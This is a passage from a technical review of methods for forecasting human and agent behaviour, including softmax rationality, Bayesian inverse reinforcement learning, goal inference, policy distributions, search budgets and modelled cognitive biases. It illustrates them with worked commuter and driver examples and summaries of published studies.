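|---|---|---|
| Person walks straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Person avoids a coffee spill unknown to the robot | Largest with adaptive β | Shortest with adaptive β |
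| Person walks to two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with adaptive β |

This is good evidence that adapting β works better than fixing it at an extreme value. But the researchers did not compare adapting β with using a well-chosen fixed value such as 1, which might have done nearly as well. The people in the recordings also could not react to the robot.

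More recent work has mainly made the method faster. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, track β together with the person's possible goals. They simulate 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor and produce about 125 forecasts a second for one person. They report a 300-fold speed-up over ordinary Python code on a standard processor, and their timings imply a speed-up of about 29-fold over compiled code on the same processor.

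They also ran a real robot among up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. At first it was too cautious, because the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space. The researchers fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone standing still. There were still some near misses, which they blame on tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour. People also adjusted their paths in response to the robot, which the model does not include. The researchers did not compare the adaptive β with a fixed one, so the study shows that the method can run in real time but not that it makes robots safer.

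The planner in *Driving is a Game* (2025) applies a related idea to simulated driving by relying less on its updated predictions of other drivers when recent predictions have been wrong. This improved its time-to-collision score on two benchmarks, especially during lane changes, where small prediction errors can quickly become dangerous.

### Agents who are still learning

A newcomer to the town may take A for a few weeks before discovering that B is better. With a single β, those early mornings count as permanent noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer who sees only actions, not rewards, can infer from someone whose choices are improving.

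They consider two kinds of learner. The first is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can predict the best action for such a learner by naming the last action it took. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the bound on the learner's total loss.

They also prove that no stronger result is possible in general. A learner who always takes the same action could value all actions equally or value only that one. No method can reliably tell these two cases apart, so the error in the inferred rewards can keep growing in proportion to the number of choices. Likewise, we can't determine the commuter's values from four walks along A.

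The second kind of learner chooses by the softmax rule, using estimates of the rewards that get closer to the truth over time. Because this learner also takes worse actions now and then, the observer can learn how much worse they are. The method is to count the actions and reverse the softmax formula:

r(a) − r(b) = (1/β) ln(n(a)/n(b)),

where n(a) is the number of times the learner has taken a. If a commuter with β = 1 takes A 27 times, B 72 times and C once, the estimated gap between B and A is 0.98 and the gap between B and C is 4.28, close to the true values of 1 and 4. One more walk along C would lower the second estimate to about 3.6.

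Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows like the square root of the number of choices made, the observer's grows only slightly faster, so the average error shrinks to zero. This holds with high probability, and only once the learner has tried every action. But the bound is very loose when some actions are rare, because it divides by the probability of the rarest one. For this commuter, the bound guarantees an error below 1 with 95% confidence only after more than 800,000 mornings, although the real error would probably be that small within about a year.

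The observer must also know β. If the assumed value is twice the real one, every estimated gap is half what it should be, no matter how long the record is. For forecasting, it matters more how closely the observer can match the learner's eventual choice probabilities. The researchers conjecture a similar guarantee for this but have not proved it.

Counting also gives the first morning as much weight as the latest. If a newcomer takes A for 20 mornings and then B for 20, the counts imply that the routes are equally good and equally likely to be chosen tomorrow, but most people would predict B. A forecaster who already knows the routes' values could do better by updating β and gradually discounting old evidence, as Fisac and colleagues do. The estimate of β would then rise as the newcomer settled on B.

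## Predicting when the goal is unknown

A forecaster can have a good value for β and still not know what the agent wants. A maximum-entropy fit deals with this by returning one set of reward weights and spreading probability over behaviour. Bayesian methods keep many possible rewards, give each a probability and average the resulting forecasts:

P(next action | record) = Σ P(next action | goal) × P(goal | record),

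where the sum covers every goal the forecaster considers. Gleave and Toyer contrast the two as a point estimate and a posterior distribution over rewards.

Suppose again that the commuter's values for routes A, B and C are equally likely to be 4, 5 and 1 or 5, 4 and 1. A forecaster who wanted a single set of values might split the difference and use 4.5, 4.5 and 1. At β = 1, the probability of A on the next morning is:

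| Forecast | Before any walks | After one walk along A | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise values | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Average over both sets | 49% | 60% | 71% |

Each walk along A favours the second set of values, so the average moves towards A. The average's total log loss over the four mornings is 1.98, compared with 2.83 for the compromise. A forecaster with a single set of values could also learn from the walks by refitting those values, as in the bakery example. Averaging matters more when very different goals fit the record, because a compromise may then match none of them.

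### What matching the features guarantees

A maximum-entropy fit gives some protection against choosing the wrong reward weights. The fit matches the demonstrator's feature averages, so an imitator who drew routes from it would, on average, get the same reward as the demonstrator under any reward that is a weighted sum of those features.

The guarantee fails if the true reward depends on something outside the feature list. In the left-turn example, three forecasts all matched an average of 0.5 left turns but gave route A probabilities of 50%, 0% and 27%. If drivers also gain a reward of 3 from a bakery on route A, the expected reward from the bakery is 1.5, 0 and 0.8 under the three forecasts.

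It also fails if the reward is not a weighted sum. Suppose drivers don't mind one left turn but lose 4 on route C, which has two left turns. The losses of the same forecasts are then 0, 1 and 0.46.

The forecaster knows the averages only from a sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, for 22 features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, about 340 independent trips are enough to put every average within 0.1 of its true value with 95% confidence. For 220 features, about 450 are enough, because the number of trips grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Ziebart and colleagues note that requiring the averages to match only within their likely error adds a penalty on large weights to the fit. The penalty is stronger for features with less certain averages.

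### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) start from a prior, which gives the probability of each reward function before the forecaster sees any behaviour. They suggest a uniform prior if the forecaster has no idea what the agent wants, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior if most states probably matter little. If a few states are goals and the rest are worth almost nothing, they suggest a prior that favours extreme values.

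Ramachandran and Amir next compute the probability of the record under each reward function. They use the action model from route choice, which applies the softmax rule at every step to the total reward from taking an action and then behaving optimally. They assume that the agent's policy does not change over time, so the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Multiplying this product by the prior for each reward function and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the posterior.

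The published formula for the posterior wrongly treats the softmax denominator as a constant, when it depends on the reward function. If the denominator is left out, adding 1 to the value of every route makes the reward function look 2.7 times as likely after one walk at β = 1, even though the predicted choices are identical.

A reward function with hundreds of states has too many possible values to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample reward functions from the posterior with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random reward function and computes the optimal policy. It then proposes a small change to the reward and checks whether the old policy is still optimal. If not, a few steps of a standard planning algorithm usually find the new optimal policy. PolicyWalk always accepts a change that raises the posterior, and accepts one that lowers it with probability equal to the ratio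 of the new posterior to the old. After enough steps, it visits each reward function roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

Planning takes most of the computation, because every proposed reward needs its own optimal policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior and N states, the number of steps grows only like N², but their proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They call this harmless because rescaling rewards doesn't change the optimal policy, but it does change how noisy the agent appears, since softmax depends on β times the reward. If that product keeps a fixed range, their bound grows exponentially with N.

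In 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian methods only in relatively simple environments, but had applied maximum causal entropy methods to simulated robots. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) narrows this gap with a sampler that needs much less computation per step and can use the gradient of the posterior to choose better moves. The sampler scales better than PolicyWalk and works with continuous states.

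Ramachandran and Amir mostly wanted to act on the agent's behalf, and they prove that planning with the average reward is enough for that. Prediction requires the whole distribution over rewards. Suppose a friend is equally likely to be a tea drinker, who values tea at 10, coffee at 0 and juice at 6, or a coffee drinker, who values tea at 0, coffee at 10 and juice at 6. The average values are 5 for tea, 5 for coffee and 6 for juice, so juice is the best drink to buy for this friend. But softmax with those averages and β = 1 predicts that the friend would choose juice 58% of the time. With the same β, either kind of drinker would choose it only 1.8% of the time, so averaging the two forecasts also gives 1.8%.

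### Inferring a driver's destination

A driver's unknown goal is often just a destination. Ziebart and colleagues infer it from the part of the route driven so far:

P(destination | route so far) is proportional to P(destination) × Z(position → destination) / Z(start → destination).

Each Z is the partition function for routes between two places, and the backward pass already computes it. The reward for the road already driven contributes the same factor to every destination's probability, so it cancels.

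Suppose a driver is equally likely to be going to West or East, each 10 from the start. After travelling 2, the driver is 8 from West and 11 from East. If we count only the shortest routes, at β = 1 the ratio is exp(−8)/exp(−10) = 7.39 for West and exp(−11)/exp(−10) = 0.37 for East, so West has a probability of 95%. At β = 0.2, which describes a much noisier driver, the odds for West fall to exp(0.6) = 1.8 to 1, a probability of only 65%.

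The forecaster can now predict the next turn. If a driver bound for West would turn left with probability 0.9 and one bound for East with probability 0.2, the average forecast of a left turn is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 87% at β = 1, and

0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 65% at β = 0.2.

Someone who assumed the driver was going to the likelier destination would predict a left turn at 90% in both cases. At β = 0.2, if the driver doesn't turn left, that forecast has a log loss of 2.30, compared with 1.06 for the average.

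Ziebart and colleagues tested destination inference on taxi trips that ended at one of five places around Pittsburgh. They estimated the prior from training trips, then predicted the destinations of withheld trips after seeing up to 40% of the route. They plotted accuracy without giving exact figures, but every point on the curve lies between 40% and 90%, compared with 20% for random guessing. They do not report how accurate the prior is alone, so it is unclear how much the partial routes contributed.

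### How people infer goals

People often guess from a few movements what others are trying to do. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether Bayesian inference with the softmax rule reproduces those guesses. They showed people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and told them the dot was an intelligent alien.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations that stopped partway and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one to four complete paths and judged which of two paths the alien would take from a new starting point.

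The researchers compared these judgments with three Bayesian models and a simple heuristic that used only the alien's latest move. These are the correlations with people's average ratings, cross-validated to limit overfitting:

| Model of the alien | Current goal | Earlier goal | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
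| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment the heuristic did almost as well as the best model, because most paths pointed clearly at one goal. The two differed when the latest move was ambiguous. When the alien walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people judged a goal less likely if the gap would have been a shortcut to it, but the heuristic ignored the missed shortcut.

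The third experiment is the closest to forecasting, since it tests the averaging formula on new behaviour. If an alien repeatedly made a detour through the same spot, people expected it to pass through that spot again from a different starting point. The fixed-goal model always gave the direct path a higher probability, and the changing-goal model predicted further arbitrary changes. Only the model that allowed for a stop along the way could predict the detour from a new starting point.

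Leaving out a type of goal can also distort the estimate of β. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best at β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model at β = 2. With a fixed goal, a change of direction could only be noise, so the best fit required a lower β, which implies a less rational alien.

These correlations are impressive, but they measure agreement with people's guesses in simple mazes. The guesses could still be wrong about real people, whose goals are not marked in advance.

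### Agents who plan only a few steps ahead

The softmax rule adds noise to each action, but it assumes that the agent knows the value of every action. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) puts the noise into the planning. The modeled agent searches for a route to its goal until a random search budget runs out. It then follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

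The observer keeps several guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the observer extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to guesses that match the movement. It also drops poor guesses and occasionally proposes new ones. This avoids solving the whole problem for every possible goal in advance.

One test used a maze in which an agent needs keys to reach coloured gems. If the agent uses its first key on a door near the blue gem and then finds that it can no longer get through the next door, the model can still infer that it wanted the blue gem. In a pilot study with eight people and ten paths, the model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian inference with softmax actions. On one path, the softmax version kept rating the wrong gem most likely even after the agent turned back, because it treated undoing a move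 as a fairly likely mistake.

The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path:

| Setting | Possible goals | Limited planning | Softmax actions | Softmax, shown the test paths beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

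Most of the limited-planning model's advantage over ordinary softmax comes from computation, since the softmax method's planning calculation failed to converge in every setting except the taxi one. The softmax version in the last column was given the states to concentrate on, which no real observer would have, and it ranked the true goal first more often than the limited-planning model did. However, the limited-planning model gave the true goal more probability in the last three settings, which matters when averaging forecasts. It also took only 0.86 seconds per step in the keys-and-gems maze, compared with 154 for ordinary softmax.

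The comparison favours the new model, because that model generated the imperfect test paths. On paths from five people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the keys-and-gems maze and 73% in the spelling task. These are good results for a model that had no information about how the people planned, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not report softmax's results on the same paths.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

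All these methods need a list of possible goals or a space of possible rewards. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses an AI model that processes images and text to propose goals from one to three demonstrations. Each proposal is a short program, such as one that places utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A robot planner then scores how sensible the demonstration would be if the person had intended what the program describes.

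The score applies the softmax rule twice, once to the choice of strategy and once to the movements that carry it out, with a separate β for each. The planner also considers strategies the person could have used but didn't, because a detour is evidence of an intended stop only if a more direct strategy was available. An explanation scores higher if it accounts for unusual details. If the person kept a mug upright all the way to a coaster, "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright" gains score relative to "put the mug on the coaster", because few efficient movements would keep the mug upright by chance.

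On 25 simulated tasks that involved moving objects around a table, the method succeeded in new scenes 30% of the time after one demonstration and 59% after three. Without the planner's scores, the same approach succeeded 19% and 22% of the time. On four tasks with a real robot arm, the full method identified the intent in three. Its plans for the four tasks succeeded in 57% of new scenes after three demonstrations, compared with 10% without the scores.

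The method keeps only the best explanation, which Zandonati and colleagues acknowledge wastes information. In the simulated tasks, the method's five best explanations included the correct intent about as often as people identified it with a single answer. Its top explanation was correct less often. A forecaster using this method should therefore keep several explanations and average over them.

### When averaging fails

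Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, even if none of them is right. Suppose the driver is going somewhere north that isn't on the list. After traveling 6, the driver is 10 from West and 13 from East. At β = 1, West again gets 95%, because the driver is still 3 closer to it. But in the earlier example the driver was on a perfectly efficient route to West. This time, a driver going to West would take the observed route only 0.25% of the time, and one going to East only 0.01% of the time.

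A forecaster can catch this by adding "somewhere else" to the list of goals. If that option has a prior of 2%, and drivers going somewhere else would take the observed route 5% of the time, its probability rises to 44%. If the driver had taken the efficient route to West instead, it would fall to 0.2%. The 5% is a guess, but even a rough guess is safer than assuming that the list is complete. Updating β also helps, because an agent whose goal is missing from the list looks noisy, which lowers the estimate of β and widens the forecast.

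The prior can also overwhelm the evidence. If the driver went East on nine of the last ten trips, West's probability in the original example falls from 95% to 69% at β = 1, and from 65% to 17% at β = 0.2. This shift is reasonable if today's trip resembles the earlier ones, but not if the earlier trips were all to work and today is Saturday. Ziebart and colleagues recommend letting the prior depend on the time of day. In one of their examples, a taxi's route west nearly rules out three eastern destinations, but the choice between the two others depends mainly on the prior.

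Giving every goal the same prior is still an assumption, and its effect depends on how the goals are listed. A forecaster who lists nine addresses in East and one in West, all equally likely, has assumed 9 to 1 odds in favour of East without any record of past trips. This is the same mistake as in the red and blue bus example, and the forecaster can similarly fix it by grouping the addresses that belong together before dividing the probability.

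## Modelling mistakes that repeat

After an agent has taken route A on four mornings, softmax with the values 4, 5 and 1 and β = 1 still gives route B a probability of 72% on the fifth. Laidlaw and Dragan show that, under the softmax rule with a fixed reward, the probability of an action depends only on the current state, so the agent's earlier actions cannot change the forecast.

That is a poor match for people, who tend to do the same thing in the same situation. A mistake that a person repeats is a *systematic error*. Adjusting β, as Horter and colleagues do, cannot make A the favourite. Assuming different rewards could, but sometimes the forecaster has good reason to trust the original ones, such as when they are the points in a game. The forecaster then has to model the mistake separately.

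### Applying softmax to policies

Laidlaw and Dragan suppose that a person settles on a policy once and then keeps to it. They apply the softmax rule to that single choice:

p(π) is proportional to exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. They call this the *Boltzmann policy distribution*. Each action the person takes is now evidence about which policy they follow. By Bayes' rule,

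P(π | record) is proportional to p(π) × π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …,

and the forecast for the next action is the average of π(a | s) over this posterior.

The commuter's policy consists of three probabilities that sum to 1. Taking A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, for example, has an expected reward of 4.2. There are infinitely many such policies, so the forecaster also has to decide how much weight to give each one before taking reward into account. Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution with one parameter, α. At α = 1, all combinations of probabilities start out equally likely. A smaller α gives more weight to policies that nearly always choose the same option, and a larger one gives more weight to policies that mix their choices.

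After four walks along A, with α = 1 and β = 1, the weight on a policy is proportional to

π(A)⁴ × exp(4π(A) + 5π(B) + π(C)).

Averaging over all policies gives A a probability of 73%, the figure in Laidlaw and Dragan's paper, with 17% for B and 10% for C. The forecast for A develops as follows:

| Walks along A so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
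| Policy distribution, β = 1 | 35% | 52% | 62% | 68% | 73% |
| Policy distribution, β = 0 | 33% | 50% | 60% | 67% | 71% |

The policy distribution's total log loss over the four mornings is 2.56, less than half of softmax's 5.31. The last row shows that very little of this improvement comes from the reward. At β = 0 the model ignores the reward and only counts walks, adding one imaginary walk along each route to the record, so five of the seven walks are along A. The commuter example is therefore good evidence for learning from the record, but almost no evidence on whether knowing the reward helps.

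The reward matters more when β is higher. At β = 10 the forecast for A starts at 10% and reaches 48% after four walks, still slightly behind B.

The choice of α also makes a large difference. Laidlaw and Dragan mostly use 0.2, which at β = 1 would give A a probability of 92% after four walks. As α approaches zero, only policies that always take the same route remain. The forecast for the first morning is then the same as ordinary softmax, but a single walk along A raises the probability of A to 1 permanently. If the commuter later took B, the log loss would be infinite, as it is for the optimal model.

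### Predicting people in Overcooked

In most environments nobody can average over all policies exactly, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that takes the current state and 1,000 random numbers as input. Each set of random numbers produces a different policy. They train the network to produce policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another. A second network learns to tell these policies from random draws from the prior, which provides a measure of how varied they are.

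To make forecasts, they draw 50,000 policies, simulate a game with each, and train a sequence model to predict the next action from everything that came before. This method requires the rules of the environment and the reward, but no recordings of people.

They tested the policy distribution on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. The data came from pairs of people playing for about three minutes in each of three kitchen layouts. Ordinary softmax predicted their actions no better than random guessing in any layout. The policy distribution did nearly as well as an imitation model trained on many other recordings from the same kitchen.

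The comparison with random guessing makes softmax look worse than it is, because most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. A model that usually predicts "stay" can score well without capturing anything about how people cook. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, softmax improved, although imitation and the policy distribution still predicted better.

Leaving out the "stay" actions also showed that the reward was useful. A version that ignored the reward, like the β = 0 row for the commuter, did about as well as the best models on the full data but did poorly without those actions. This is probably because the reward connects different situations. The prior treats each state separately, so without a reward, what a player does at the onion box gives no information about what they will do at the stove. With a reward, the value of fetching an onion depends on what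 the player does with it.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to work with each model of a person, then paired them with a simulated human. Partners trained on the policy distribution scored consistently higher than those trained on softmax. Letting partners remember the human's earlier actions made little difference, even though adapting to the individual is the method's main attraction. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory are harder to train.

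In Overcooked the reward is clear, since everyone is trying to deliver soup. *AssistanceZero* (2025) found a similar failure when people built houses in Minecraft, where models based on reward alone predicted people's actions poorly and built faster than people did. Models that combined planning with imitation predicted well. Among the imitation models, one that used the player's history beat one that used only the current state, which supports the idea that earlier actions help predict later ones.

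### Modelling a limited search

The policy distribution can learn that the commuter takes A, but it offers no reason. Perhaps B is better but harder to find.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that the softmax formula includes the true value of each action but not the effort needed to discover it. Suppose two mazes have equally short paths to the best exit, but one path is obvious and finding the other requires checking dozens of dead ends. Softmax gives the same forecast for both mazes, but a person with limited patience may well settle for a worse exit in the second.

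Their model replaces the noise with a search that stops early:

π(a | s) = Σ P(b) π_b(a | s).

Here b is the *inference budget*, such as the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and π_b is how an agent with that budget would choose. Nobody observes the budget, so the forecaster fits the probabilities P(b) to the choices of each person or group, and can fit the reward at the same time.

Many search methods are *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any point and return the best answer so far. A search that looks 20 steps ahead first looks 1 step ahead, then 2, then 3, so a single run gives the forecasts for every budget up to 20 steps. This is faster than running a separate search for each budget.

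Suppose route B owes its value to a shortcut beyond the second junction. Someone who looks only one junction ahead thinks the routes are worth 4, 2 and 1, and at β = 1 takes A 84% of the time. Someone who looks further knows the real values and takes A 27% of the time. A forecaster who starts out undecided between these two people will be 99% sure of the first after four walks along A, and will forecast A at 84%. (This assumes that the commuter always looks equally far. Jacob and colleagues let the budget vary from one decision to the next.)

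Now the council puts up a sign at the front door showing the walking time for each route. The search model predicts that the commuter will switch to B, because finding the shortcut no longer takes effort. A forecaster who had learned only that the commuter takes A would miss the change.

Jacob and colleagues tested the idea in three settings. The scores are the percentages of correct predictions:

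| Task | Inferred budget | Rival model | No lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | 44 | 20 | 5 |
| Colour descriptions, grouped by players' skill | 84.0 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| Colour descriptions, grouped by difficulty | 82.7 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Chess, grouped by players' rating | 44.17 | 43.77 | 42.06 |

In the maze experiment, the simulated agents had search budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly, whereas the rival softmax model fitted much the same β to every agent. But the agents searched exactly as the method's model assumes, so the result shows only that the fitting works when that model is right.

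The other tasks used real people. In the colour task, a speaker describes one of three colours so a listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will interpret the words. Softmax did about as well as the budget model when the researchers grouped games by skill, and better when they grouped them by difficulty.

The rival chess model also searches, but it varies how strongly players rely on their first impressions of a move rather than how long they search. A model that infers the search budget beat it by only 0.4 percentage points. Most of the improvement over pure imitation came from adding search, since a search with one fixed budget scored 43.64%.

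The fitted budgets are more encouraging than the accuracy. They rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as they should if they measure how much a player thinks.

### Newer evidence on search

Chess clocks provide another way to check that budgets vary. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compares imitation models with and without access to the clock. When players were critically short of time, the model without the clock lost 14.9 hundredths of a pawn less per move than people did. With the clock, the difference was 1.4. The clock-aware model also matched the human blunder rate in 183,426 positions from actual time scrambles. Given the same positions with a comfortable amount of time, it blundered in 9.0% of them. These models imitate players and do not search with a budget, but the result is strong evidence that one fixed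 level of skill cannot describe a player.

The best recent test of varying foresight in people is Kim, Jeong and colleagues' *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026). They train several policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, using a learned estimate for the reward beyond those steps. Another network sets how much weight each policy gets in each state, so the model can predict that the same person will look far ahead on an empty road and only a little way ahead in traffic.

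Kim, Jeong and colleagues fitted the model to 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, then predicted actions in street layouts and traffic scenarios held out of the training data. Accuracy was 64.7% for the pedestrians and 71.8% for the drivers, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes people plan without a limit. These gains are much larger than in chess. But nobody observed how far ahead the participants looked, and the researchers call the fitted weights a proxy for this distance.

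Some situations can't reveal a person's budget. If B looks best at every depth of search, seeing the commuter walk along B is no evidence of how far ahead they look. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the environment before collecting any data. They simulate agents that take a penalty to uncover hidden rewards in a branching tree, and calculate which trees should reveal the most about the agents' planning horizon and memory. No tree was best for every purpose. The study used only simulated agents, and the computation needed for exact plans grows exponentially with the horizon.

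The number of steps an agent looks ahead may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the search that language models wrote out while playing a board game. The models looked considerably fewer moves ahead than people, for whom earlier research had inferred four to six. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no significant difference. A budget that covers only depth would leave out the number of first moves considered, which mattered more for these models.

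### Writing in a known bias

Sometimes the forecaster already has a good idea of which mistakes the agent makes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models an agent with two specific flaws: false beliefs, and preferences that change as a reward gets closer.

The commuter may take A because of a false belief that B is shut. With only A and C to choose from, softmax at β = 1 gives A a probability of 95%. If the forecaster initially puts the chance of this false belief at 10%, seeing the commuter take A four times raises that chance to 95% and the forecast for A to 92%. Even if the initial chance is only 1%, the forecast for A reaches 70% after the same four walks. The belief can also persist, since someone who never goes near B will not find out that it is open.

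Evans and colleagues model changing preferences with *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and steps of one day, an agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

Suppose the commuter goes out for lunch. A doughnut gives 10 straight away and costs 8 in regret one step later. A café lunch gives 6. The doughnut shop is four steps from the office, and the café is two steps beyond it. At k = 1 the options are worth:

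| Where the commuter is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the office | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 6 | 2 |
| Total without discounting | 2 | 6 |

So the commuter sets out for the café but stops for a doughnut, and does the same the next day. Softmax applied to the undiscounted totals at β = 1 gives the doughnut a probability of 1.8%.

Evans and colleagues call an agent like this commuter Naive, because it doesn't foresee its change of mind. A Sophisticated agent does. If a detour that avoids the shop adds one step, the café is worth 0.75 by that route, which is more than 0.67, so the Sophisticated agent takes the detour every day. Both agents have the same preferences and discount at the same rate, so a forecaster also needs to know which type the commuter is.

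Evans and colleagues infer an agent's preferences, beliefs, discount rate, noise and type together by checking every combination on a grid. In one test, an agent chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The model assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café, because the café trip avoided passing a doughnut shop. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

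Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, that is very weak evidence of a majority. The test also compares the model with people's opinions about an invented agent, so it does not show that the model forecasts real behaviour well. Evans and colleagues warn that a model can predict a smoker's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about whether the smoker wants to quit.

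Building a bias into a model requires decisions beyond which bias to include. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that only exponential discounting keeps preferences consistent over time. For every other kind, the modeller has to decide how the agent deals with its own future changes of mind, and there are several reasonable options.

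### What a bias can reveal

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a biased person's preferences are often easier to infer than an optimal person's if the forecaster models the bias correctly.

The lunch example shows why. If we ignore noise, a commuter who doesn't discount and goes to the café reveals only that the café is worth more than 2. The Naive commuter who heads for the café but gives in at the doughnut shop reveals more. The café must be worth at least 4.7 for this commuter to plan on it at the office, and less than 18 for them to choose the doughnut at the shop door.

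Chan and colleagues simulated many kinds of bias, each by changing one part of the standard formula for planning. In a driving task with four equally likely rewards, a car that planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all of them. A forecaster inferring the reward from that behaviour had a log loss of 1.38, almost the same as the 1.39 from guessing. A car that planned only three steps ahead behaved differently when its reward put a lot of weight on speed, and the log loss fell to 0.69, about the same as guessing between two rewards instead of four.

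This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues interpreted biased agents with softmax instead, their inferences were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. But in many cases, a model with the right type of bias at the wrong strength still gave much better results than softmax, and for short-sighted agents, so did a model with the wrong formula for short-sightedness. The researchers simulated all of these agents because they would not know the true reward of real people.

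### Inferring biases from behaviour

Recent work tries to measure biases instead of assuming them, so far mostly in simulation. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models an agent whose memories decay. The agent acts sensibly on what it remembers, but its memories may be wrong, as when a person looks for a phone in several places where it could not be. The method tracks many guesses about the agent's memory at once. It worked out how forgetful simulated agents were after observing fewer than 100 steps in a small maze. The forecaster must already know how the maze works and what general form the forgetting takes.

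In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer what drivers fail to notice. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to overlook traffic cones, ice and parked cars, and recorded 125 trips by each. A tendency to overlook cones was easier to detect than a tendency to overlook parked cars. In their model, drivers pay attention to things that matter for the trip, and avoiding a parked car matters so much that they usually notice it despite the bias. The biases with the worst potential consequences are therefore the hardest to measure from ordinary driving.

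In these examples, the agent's mistake is in its beliefs rather than its choice of action. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, provide a general framework that covers both kinds of mistake. One part of their model turns observations into beliefs and another turns beliefs into actions, and each can have its own bias and its own limit on how much information it uses. They note that the vast majority of earlier methods assume the demonstrator is ideal or close to it.

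### Choosing a model of the mistake

| | Policy distribution | Search budget | Explicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | None in advance if the reward is known, then a few minutes of the person's actions | Enough choices to fit a budget for each person or group | Possibly only a few choices, if the right bias is on the list |
| Computation | Heavy training for each environment, then quick forecasts | One search per decision covers all budgets | A separate plan for each combination of reward, belief and bias |
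| Main assumption | The person keeps to one policy | The person searches in the way the model does | The forecaster knows the form of the bias |

The amount of data needed depends heavily on the task. In chess, Jacob and colleagues fitted budgets with about 75,000 moves, but only after learning to evaluate positions from 6 million others. Modelling more biases explicitly quickly increases the number of combinations to consider. Five unknowns with ten possible values each already give 100,000.

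The policy distribution is the sensible default when the forecaster knows the reward and will watch the same person in the same place, because it needs no theory of why the mistake happens. Modelling a search budget or an explicit bias is worth the extra assumptions when the person is about to learn something new. Both the policy distribution and the search models have clearly improved predictions of real people, though the search models' gains in chess were small. The evidence for explicit biases comes mainly from simulations and from human judgements about fictional agents.

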